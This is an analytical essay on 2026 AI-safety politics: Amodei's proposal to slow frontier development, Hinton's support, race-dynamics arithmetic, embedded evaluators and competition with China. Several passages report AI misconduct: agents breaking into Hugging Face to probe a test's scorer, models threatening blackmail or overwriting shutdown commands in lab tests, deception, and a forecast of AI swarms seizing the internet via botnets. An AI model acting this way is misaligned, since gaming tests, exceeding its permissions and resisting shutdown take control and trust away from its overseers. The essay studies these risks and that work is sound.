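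Fortune (2026) observed that senior people had been making a similar argument since 2023. But Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and colleagues who were staying at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He clarified that the risk from existing models was low, GDN Online reported. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk seemed "not unreasonable".

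Some people dismissed all this as marketing by a company about to sell shares. That is hard to argue in Coxon's case, because he told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). The charge is stronger against Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for Anthropic. But Hubinger had told potential investors that the company did not know how to make its most important future product safe. A company could profit from a reputation for building powerful AI, but that admission would be an unusual way to market it.

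On Wednesday 9 September, Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to develop the method of training models on human feedback. He had a reputation for relative optimism, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe.

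Christiano announced at the same time that he was returning to OpenAI, but reporters disagreed about his new role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put him on the boards of both the company and its non-profit parent, while Semafor had him joining a non-profit "safety team". The OpenAI Foundation's own announcement shows that he became a director of the Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and a member of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the whole organisation. On the board of the for-profit company, he is only a non-voting observer. He remained an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but agreed not to take part in any of its model evaluations or its work on OpenAI.

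### Why each company waited for the others

So senior people at both companies thought a slowdown might be necessary, while both companies were still building more powerful AI systems. Amodei and Hassabis had each said that a slower pace would be safer but that they couldn't slow down alone. A simple model shows why sincere people might get stuck this way and what could change their situation.

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. If both race, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 2 and the other loses 2. The world becomes safer only if both slow down, because one racing company is enough to build something dangerous. Each company values that safety at 1. These numbers are illustrative.

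| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B slows, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. If B races, A scores 0 by racing and −2 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing in either case. B faces the same choice, so both race and score 0, although each would have scored 1 if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios used as a comparison in July.

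But a company with these preferences would race even if it knew its rival had slowed, which isn't what Anthropic said it would do. Raising the value of safety from 1 to 3 describes a company that would keep Anthropic's pledge. A now gets 3 by slowing alongside B and only 2 by racing ahead of it. A still prefers to race if B races, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. If that probability is *p*, slowing gives A an average score of 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and racing gives it 2*p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above two thirds. More generally, if a lead is worth *L* and safety is worth *D*, A should slow when *p* is greater than *L*/*D*.

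So companies can disagree about slowing down because they disagree about the danger. One that sees little danger has a *D* smaller than its *L*, and no assurance about its rivals will persuade it, since the chance that they slow too would have to be greater than 1. One that values safety at 20 should slow if it sees more than a one in ten chance that its rival will too. That makes it awkward for a company whose alignment lead fears human extinction to insist on firm assurances first. Anthropic could reply that staying ahead also protects the world, because otherwise a less careful company would be in front. In the model this raises *L* along with *D*, and a company that relies on the argument can justify racing however dangerous it thinks the race is.

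Verification would raise *p*, which would help a company that wants to slow. A company with the preferences in the table also needs to face a penalty for cheating. Suppose both companies have agreed to slow, and a company that cheats pays a fine of 4 if inspectors catch it. Cheating then gives an average of 2 minus four times the chance of detection. Complying gives 1, so cheating is the worse choice once the chance of detection exceeds one in four. A large enough fine can therefore deter cheating even if inspection is far from perfect. But companies can't easily fine each other, and an agreement among competitors to slow down might break competition law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out when he signed the employees' letter. Both problems are good reasons to involve a government.

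Real companies also have more than one rival. If A has four, and each independently has a 90% chance of slowing, the chance that all four slow is about 66%, just below the two thirds that A needs. If a Chinese lab with even odds of slowing is a fifth rival, the chance that all five slow falls to 33%. The summer's warnings had raised *D* for many people, but when Amodei drew on those events in his essay of 12 September, nobody had yet built the inspection system that would raise *p*.

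## 12 September 2026: what Amodei proposed

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of Saturday 12 September. He reversed his January position and wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, although he expected that progress would still seem fast. He wanted to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company, to have companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two proposals depended on others.

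### Two reasons and a forecast

One of Amodei's reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were getting better at building their successors. He wrote that this process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, so companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic's June figures on how much of its code Claude was writing support the claim that models were helping to build their successors, but they are weaker evidence that capabilities were improving faster.

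His other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task. That goes a little beyond the findings of Wijk and colleagues, whose investigation he linked to. The agents were mainly seeking information about the test's scorer, which was relevant to passing the test. ABC News noted that some researchers objected to the word "rogue" because the AI was pursuing a goal humans had set.

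Amodei's argument doesn't depend on the agents being fanatical. He conceded that the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worried about a later swarm that is more capable and no better aligned. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the scale would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He also told every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

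Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, calls the botnet forecast the essay's testable claim because it includes a mechanism, a timeline (March to September 2027) and a damage figure. But Amodei was forecasting what a swarm could do if alignment failed to improve. An attack on that scale would prove him right, but if none happens in 2027, he may have been wrong or companies may have listened to him.

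### What the extra time is for

A slowdown could delay medical cures, and Amodei has personal reasons to take that seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a great many people would die because of a year's delay.

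He thought the delay worthwhile because researchers could now learn so much from current models, which he called "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment. The public would also have longer to decide how it wanted people to use the technology. If the botnet marks one of those critical levels, a delay of one to two years would move his forecast to between March 2028 and September 2029.

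Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, doubts that this is nearly enough. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* responds to the follow-up essay that Amodei published in November. Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He wants many years of slowdown. He disagrees less with the September essay, whose claim holds if an extra year could greatly reduce the risk, even if the remaining risk is far too high. His objection is much harder to answer when applied to Amodei's November claim that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

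Amodei still did not want companies to halt training. His point that current models are a gold mine for researchers is a weak argument for pacing over a pause, because researchers could study those models just as well while nobody trained a bigger one. The 2023 letter explicitly allowed for such research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives better reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

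### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic immediately adopted one part of the plan, in which a frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access much like an employee's. Amodei named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. They would look at the training process as well as the finished model, so they might notice a problem before the company had a product to sell. Anthropic offered them desks, access badges and company laptops.

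Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Under the terms he offered, according to Parekh, evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic can remove material only for reasons of security, law, or its own or other companies' commercial confidentiality, and the evaluators may say publicly when a removal mattered. Commercial confidentiality could cover a lot, so the right to disclose such removals is probably the evaluators' most valuable one.

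Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and banks cooperate because they fear large fines, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, noting that he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn that much from the same funders, he argues, they depend on the industry. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

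Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed. The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite support his point about compulsion, because American law already required Enron to have an auditor. The problem was that Enron chose and paid the firm. A law that only required every AI company to have evaluators might fail in the same way unless someone else chose and paid the evaluators.

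Amodei's best reply is that he also called on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies, and that in the meantime Anthropic could bind only itself. METR's record offers some reassurance too, since two of its staff helped write the most detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, which was embarrassing for OpenAI. But OpenAI excluded the total damage from what they could investigate. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has there. Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November.

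Even excellent evaluators can only check promises that a company has made. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would make each company more confident that its rivals were slowing, but only if the rivals also hosted evaluators and all the companies had a limit on speed that the evaluators could verify.

### Coordination among democracies

Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". According to Parekh's summary, Amodei would like regulation to cover every American frontier lab, so that none falls behind by slowing down, while the companies develop voluntary standards in parallel. In September no such regulation existed and no company had signed such an agreement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed President Trump's resistance, competition and the profit motive among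 the obstacles.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the voluntary version of Amodei's proposal. It generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, and a promise by rivals to improve their products more slowly resembles such an agreement. Amodei therefore suggested a government waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Altman lent this view some support when he said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. He was right about much of the work, since a company can admit evaluators or hold back a worrying model without consulting its competitors. A waiver matters mainly for joint limits on speed. If a law imposed the same limit on every lab, a waiver would be largely unnecessary, because the labs would be obeying the law rather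 than colluding.

Regulators would also have to decide what to limit. Amodei considered caps on inputs to AI development, such as the computing power for a training run or the amount of AI a company uses in its own AI research, but thought companies could game them too easily. He preferred checkpoints based on what a model can do. For example, a model that can break out of common sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers run untrusted software, would need certified alignment properties before release.

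A checkpoint of this kind would measure the danger directly, whereas a cap on computing power gets looser every time engineers find a more efficient way to train. But a checkpoint that applied only at release would have missed the July attack, the incident that persuaded Amodei to write, because OpenAI never meant to release the more capable model involved. Automated AI research also happens inside companies, so regulators would need to apply the checkpoint to internal use too. Evaluators with access to the training process could help them do so.

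### How much time the lead over China can buy

Under Amodei's proposal, American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in May that a Commerce Department analysis had put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* estimates a lag of several months or more.

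If Chinese labs keep their current pace, an eight-month lead lets American companies delay their progress by a total of eight months before the Chinese catch up, however gently the Americans slow down. At half speed, the Americans would make 8 months' worth of progress in 16 months, while the Chinese would make 16 months' worth and close the gap. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last 32 months, in which the Americans would make 24 months' worth of progress. The delay is eight months in both cases, which is less than the year or two that Amodei wanted.

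Amodei sees export controls as a way to gain more time. If a shortage of chips also held Chinese labs to three-quarters of their former speed, American companies could run at half speed for 32 months before losing their lead, and would gain 16 months instead of 8. According to Parekh, Amodei asked for a ban on selling advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling, remote access to chips, theft of model weights, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. He had proposed much the same in January, though by his own account American policymakers had largely rejected it.

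The arithmetic is probably too pessimistic in assuming that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. Labs that rely on distillation would have less to copy if the leading models improved more slowly. The eight-month figure is also an estimate for a single model, made before the acceleration that Amodei says began in the summer.

### Agreement with Beijing

A deal with China would remove the ceiling, but only governments can make one. Amodei thought the most feasible deal was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to get both sides to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He considered a full pause unlikely any time soon.

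Amodei defended the speed limit by arguing, in a passage quoted by ABC News, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage and may make everyone much safer. Cold War treaties similarly capped the number of missiles while letting each country keep its deterrent. The comparison is weakest on verification, since training runs are easier to hide than silos, as Anthropic had acknowledged in June. It would be even harder for inspectors to tell from outside whether a data centre was running customer requests or automated research.

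Amodei would keep as much of the American lead as possible and negotiate while ahead. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks the lead is far shorter than the slowdown the world needs, so an international agreement is probably essential. The pause would use up part of the lead and might not persuade Beijing. If China insisted on racing anyway, Lifland would resume development as slowly as he could without losing.

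All of these calculations depend on the assumption that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. Amodei argued that Chinese developers would take alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if nothing went wrong, he argued, China could dominate democracies militarily, perhaps with AI-controlled drones.

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A better model doesn't produce drones without minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. He adds that, by available estimates, America has more than ten times as many data centres as China. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the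 Chinese state. Finally, he argues that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time, which could tempt it to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI.

Amodei's botnet forecast provides some of the detail Bauschard wants. Bauschard accepts that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could carry out cyberattacks that America could neither detect nor recover from. A swarm that can take over the internet would be that sort of weapon, and using it would not require a drone factory. The charge of contradiction does not defeat the alignment argument either, because a Chinese system that escaped control would endanger everyone whether or not it obeyed Beijing.

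However, Amodei can't easily claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks, because one of his two reasons for writing was an American company's failure to prevent them. If careless development is the danger, how carefully each lab works matters as well as which country it is in. If America's advantage in computing is as large as Bauschard's figure for data centres suggests, its lead may be more durable than Amodei fears, and its companies could slow down more without losing it.

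### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed to

The heads of three rival AI companies responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, whose AI company now belongs to SpaceX, quoted the essay on X an hour after it appeared and wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz found this startling, saying Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. At 12:30 p.m. Altman posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through.

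Altman went furthest, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too. OpenAI had already accepted that progress in capabilities might slow, in a policy statement published days before Amodei's essay that supported working with other labs, with or without the government's help. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman's explanation that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He thought monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, were worth their significant costs. This is a weaker commitment than a limit on speed, because the slowdown is a by-product of taking more care, and a company that found a cheaper way to monitor its models could go as fast as before.

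Altman promised to let evaluators in, Musk endorsed the essay without promising anything, and Hassabis endorsed its direction. None of them accepted a particular limit, so Berkowitz overstated their commitment when he wrote that the moguls had "vowed to limit themselves". He himself wondered whether they would agree on what "slow" means. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, so a voluntary agreement would have left out at least one large American developer.

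David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. The companies had endorsed more than they were bound to do. In September, the only binding commitment was the one on evaluators, and Anthropic was bound by its own promise rather than by law.

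Anthropic had already answered the dare in June, when it argued that one lab stopping alone would achieve little. Evaluators are also a sensible place to begin, because no company has much reason to trust a rival's promise to slow until somebody can check it. This explains why Anthropic didn't slow down alone, but not why the companies that agreed with Amodei couldn't at least have announced what limit each would accept if the others did the same. Such a conditional promise wouldn't have required them to slow down until their rivals joined in, and it would have given the evaluators something to verify.

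### Whether an industry leader should set the pace

Karpf's broader objection is that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way. He believes Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Altman, by contrast, said in an interview released on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

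Karpf wants the government to decide the rules itself rather than adopt Amodei's. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. An advantage of liability is that no company can design it around its own practices. But it usually applies after the harm is done, and a court can't do much about an irreversible loss of control over AI.

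Amodei's fullest reply on self-interest is his "race to the top" argument, which he explained in more detail in November. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

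On the day Amodei announced the evaluators, Altman promised to copy them, which is good evidence that one company's example can influence another. But evaluators are cheap for companies of this size, while a limit that held back their best models would be expensive. Karpf's objection is therefore strongest against the vaguest parts of the plan. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason for legislators, rather than Anthropic, to decide where the checkpoints go, who certifies a model and who pays the evaluators, but it doesn't make a speed limit a bad idea.

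## 14 September 2026: what Hinton endorsed

Hinton gave his interview on the Monday after Amodei's essay. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had already responded favourably to the essay. In Wood's paraphrase, Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible. He then mostly made his own argument, which leads to a stricter conclusion than Amodei's.

### The interview

Hinton told Radio National that most experts now expect AI systems to exceed human intelligence within a decade. He said nobody knows whether people can control such systems, and that it would be foolish to build them before somebody has solved that problem. He also thought experts were estimating the risk by instinct because they had so little evidence. He would say only that it is well above 1% and well below 99%, about the same range he gave in an earlier interview that Fortune quoted.

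When the interviewer asked how a superintelligent system could do irreparable harm, Hinton mentioned engineered viruses, mass manipulation, and attacks on banking, power and water systems. But he said there were too many routes to list, and listing them missed the point. RNZ (2025) had quoted him refusing to speculate for the same reason. He thinks the task is to ensure that the system never wants to cause harm.

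To illustrate his reasoning, suppose defenders identify 50 routes to catastrophe and build a defence against each that has a 99% chance of holding. If the defences succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 50 hold is only about 60%. A system smarter than the defenders may also find a route they never thought of, but it would not be looking for one if it had no wish to do harm.

However, this covers only the danger that AI itself turns on people. In early 2024 Hinton had distinguished that danger from bad people misusing AI, and IT World Canada quoted him calling misuse the more urgent problem. A sufficiently obedient model could help a terrorist make a virus even if it had no harmful goals. Defences against particular routes are still useful for preventing misuse, because terrorists are easier to stop than a superintelligence. It is also harder to check a system's goals than whether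 a defence works, especially if the system can tell when people are testing it.

Hinton ended with behaviour that researchers had already observed. "We've seen them threatening to blackmail people if they're turned off," he said, adding that models had learned to deceive. The blackmail took place in laboratory tests, so it is evidence of what models will try in an artificial setting.

### Do most experts expect it within a decade?

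Hinton attributed the ten-year forecast to most experts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecasts gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Hinton's decade ends in 2036, 11 years earlier.

That milestone differs from superintelligence because it requires machines to succeed at every task, including physical ones, so a single exception would delay it. A model that outperformed every living mathematician, programmer and chemist but was a mediocre marriage counsellor would miss the milestone, yet people would have good reason to worry about losing control of it.

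The wording of a question can also move the answer by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of every occupation, the date with even odds was 2116, 69 years later than when they asked about tasks. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why the dates should be so far apart. The discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on any single survey date.

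The survey also came well before the summer of 2026, when Amodei says progress became drastically faster. Some respondents would probably give earlier dates now, but their combined forecast of 2047 would have to be at least 11 years earlier to agree with Hinton.

Hinton may have had in mind the people who build frontier models, who tend to expect superhuman AI sooner. In January, Amodei thought AI might match human abilities in one or two years, and Hassabis expected it to take five to ten. Both have seen more of the newest models than most academics have, but they run companies that benefit when people believe such forecasts.

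Hinton's own predictions have been less definite than the one he attributed to others. At a New York conference in late May, he predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Results in mathematics since then make that prediction look cautious. He was vaguer about when AI would match Albert Einstein, saying it might not happen in the next few years but he expected to see "things like that" within 20. A superintelligence would presumably have to be at least that good at physics, so this forecast leaves room for superintelligence to arrive well after 2036. By November he was telling a Toronto audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*.

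Hinton's claim about most experts therefore goes further than this survey supports, although ten years is a reasonable forecast for an individual to make. His condition for building superintelligence doesn't depend on the date, since building a system nobody can control would be as foolish in 2050 as in 2035. The date matters more to the case for slowing down now, because researchers with two decades to work on control might not need extra time. Someone who doubts the ten-year forecast could still support Amodei, since the botnet Amodei fears requires only a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

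### Where Hinton goes further than Amodei

Amodei wants companies to keep training their models but improve them more slowly. Hinton wants no one to build a system smarter than people until someone knows how to control it. Both think safety research has fallen behind and needs time to catch up, but they differ over what to do if it doesn't.

Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the current pace. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, which would make it up to 12. If researchers need nine years to learn how to control it, they finish in time without a slowdown. If they need 11, they finish in time only if Amodei's plan gains the full two years. If they need 20, companies that gain only those two years could build superintelligence eight years before anyone knows how to control it. Under Hinton's condition, they would wait 20 years, and if researchers never succeeded, nobody would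 ever build it.

The benefit of a short delay also depends on the timeline. Two more years would lengthen Hinton's ten-year timeline by a fifth, but would at least double the time available on the timeline Amodei gave in January. So Amodei could reasonably think a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while someone with a longer timeline could see it as a small improvement.

Amodei would probably object that these examples treat control as something researchers either have or lack. In his November essay, he argued that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and he criticised people who imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. By his reasoning, 12 years of good work could make superintelligence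 much safer even if a complete solution took 20.

Hinton doesn't think the risk is fixed either. He told Kennedy in November that there was a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity, but that people could still do a lot to prevent it and were not putting in nearly enough effort. It remains unclear how much safety would satisfy him. If "solved" means certainty, his condition amounts to a permanent ban, since engineers can't offer certainty about even much simpler machines. If he would accept a very small risk, he and Amodei could agree about when to proceed, though they might still disagree about whether anyone had reached that point.

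The most important difference between Amodei and Hinton is over what developers should do while nobody knows whether AI can be built safely. Amodei believes it can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Hinton would have developers wait until they know how. In the meantime, a careful company could continue under Amodei's rule but could not take the final step under Hinton's. Hinton says nobody yet knows how to build AI safely, so by his account the prohibition already applies.

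Amodei is stricter than Hinton about the models that come before superintelligence. Hinton's condition doesn't limit them, and neither did the ban he supported in October 2025. By backing Amodei, he partly filled that gap. This is useful because developers may not know in advance which model will be the first they can't control.

Their positions are closest on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all, and his November outline for legislation included speed limits to prevent its full form. Kennedy got the impression that Hinton did not want developers to reach that point without sufficient regulation and safety systems. Once AI can build its successors without help, people might have very little time to notice that the next system will be a superintelligence.

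They also agree that AI development as a whole will not stop. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a 6 October podcast, reports that Hinton, when asked, rejected the choice between racing ahead and stopping entirely. He thought AI was already too useful and too profitable for development to end. He said only some companies and countries would be willing to slow down.

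That creates a difficulty for Hinton, because if development continues and nobody solves the control problem first, somebody will presumably build the system he says it would be foolish to build. His condition is best read as a judgement about what developers ought to do, since he doesn't seem confident that they will do it. Amodei has a similar problem, because his plan also depends on companies and governments that may not cooperate. But if China refuses, his fallback is for America to keep its lead and use it carefully. Hinton was unconvinced by Anthropic's argument for carrying on in case China gets there first. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it may not matter much which country builds it.

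### What his support leaves open

On the radio Hinton backed Amodei's warning, but Wood does not report him endorsing embedded evaluators, antitrust waivers or any of the plan's other details. According to Huxiu, he was more specific in October, giving the plan an A and Amodei an A+ for the courage to propose it publicly. He was impressed that the head of a frontier company would admit that its commercial interests might conflict with safety. He observed that large AI companies generally say they support reasonable regulation but tend to dislike it once it turns into specific rules.

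Hinton gave the whole plan an A, but he didn't necessarily accept every part of it. Amodei wants America to preserve its lead over China through export controls while it negotiates, and he defends this partly with the argument about China that didn't convince Hinton. When the podcast's host asked Hinton which AI leader he trusted most, he chose Jeff Dean, a Google scientist and longtime colleague, over Amodei, Altman and Hassabis.

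His support doesn't settle how much slower companies should go either. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve. He defines it as choosing the speed of development, which could mean speeding up when society is comfortable with its security and slowing down when institutions can't cope. People who want a 10% reduction in speed and people who want a 90% reduction can both support that. Leicht also warns that while the idea stays this vague, opponents will accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. For example, critics could easily accuse Hinton of wanting to halt AI, though superintelligence is the only thing he has said nobody should build yet.

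Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder because progress would later resume from a worse position. That is a reasonable objection to the fixed six-month pause in the 2023 letter, but it is less persuasive against Hinton's condition, since development would resume only after somebody had worked out how to control the result. Even so, the countries that waited could end up worse off if another country ignored the condition.

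Lifland's position falls in the wide gap between Amodei's and a permanent ban. He wants an immediate pause, with an exception if China insists on racing. On the radio, Hinton didn't call for an immediate pause or mention an exception for China, so he is less strict than Lifland about today's models and possibly stricter about superintelligence.

### Why he now supports a slowdown

When asked at the Toronto event in early 2024 whether AI was moving too fast, Hinton said it certainly was, according to IT World Canada, but that he didn't think the choice between fast and slow was the right way to phrase the problem. He rejected slowing down as a remedy because he thought it was not feasible and that the main point was to make AI benevolent.

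He has kept the second part of that view. Making AI benevolent is much the same task as ensuring that it never wants to harm people, and he can support a slowdown to gain time for it. His claim about feasibility is harder to reconcile with his support for Amodei. In his remarks that autumn, as reported by Wood, Huxiu, Field and Kennedy, he did not explain why he now supported something he had called infeasible.

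He did explain how some of his related beliefs had changed. In November he said that superintelligence was closer than he had thought. In October, Huxiu reports, he was concerned that recent AI agents had crossed the boundaries people set for them, so a theoretical danger was becoming an engineering problem. He had also just co-written a paper on automated AI research with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. They warned that each generation of AI might speed up work on the next, but acknowledged that the evidence was preliminary and that shortages of computing power or data could limit the effect. These concerns make extra time more valuable and may well have influenced him, but he didn't give them as the reason for his change of position. They also have little bearing on whether companies will agree to slow down.

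Another possible reason is that the companies' stated positions had changed. In 2024, Hinton took the failure of OpenAI's board to remove Altman as evidence that profit would defeat any attempt to slow down. By the time Hinton spoke to Radio National, Altman and the owner of a rival company had agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. This could reasonably have made Hinton more hopeful, but that too is an inference, and in October he still expected some companies and countries to refuse.

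The explanation that requires the smallest change in Hinton's views is that he thinks a slowdown is worth requesting even though it may not happen. His remarks to Kennedy fit this explanation. He asked whether a person worried about safety should join a company like Anthropic in the hope that it gets there first, "Or would you just try and slow everything down anyway?" Kennedy places him firmly among those who would try to slow things down. In 2024 he had treated the fact that a slowdown was unlikely as a reason not to ask for one. By the autumn of 2026 he no longer did, though he had not said that its prospects were good.

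## What was known about keeping AI under control

Hinton said that nobody knows whether people can control AI smarter than themselves. He did not mean that today's models are already beyond control, or that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Researchers can observe whether people control today's models, but they have to extrapolate to say whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence. Whether any method could work is mostly a theoretical question. Much of the evidence that people cite on one of these questions is little help in answering the others.

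### Hinton's argument, step by step

At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Hinton restated his 2023 argument about subgoals as a prediction. He said smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals that help with almost any goal: staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). If people get in the way of an AI that is smarter than they are, Hinton expects the AI to win, because he knows of almost no cases of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one.

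*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example Hinton gave in September 2026. Somebody asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one works out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. Intelligence makes the AI safer in this example, but only if the AI both understands and cares what people meant. Hinton thinks present systems do not care about this: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

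There is good evidence that AI agents set their own subgoals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises much of the research on AI deception but accepts that agents do this. For instance, an agent solving a coding problem may decide by itself to download software that would help.

The claim that survival and control are useful for most goals, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is largely a matter of logic. In its mathematical version, gaining power increases a system's expected success, averaged over every goal it could theoretically have. But developers don't pick goals at random. If 90 out of 100 conceivable goals favoured seizing power, a developer who could reliably instil one of the other ten would have little to fear from the 90. The argument is therefore more worrying the less reliably developers can choose a system's goals.

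Models have sometimes acted as the argument predicts. In an experiment described by Summerfield and colleagues, researchers told models to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions not to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test rather than to survive. This fits Hinton's remark about their main concern better than his prediction about staying alive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the company's own incidents partly to a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

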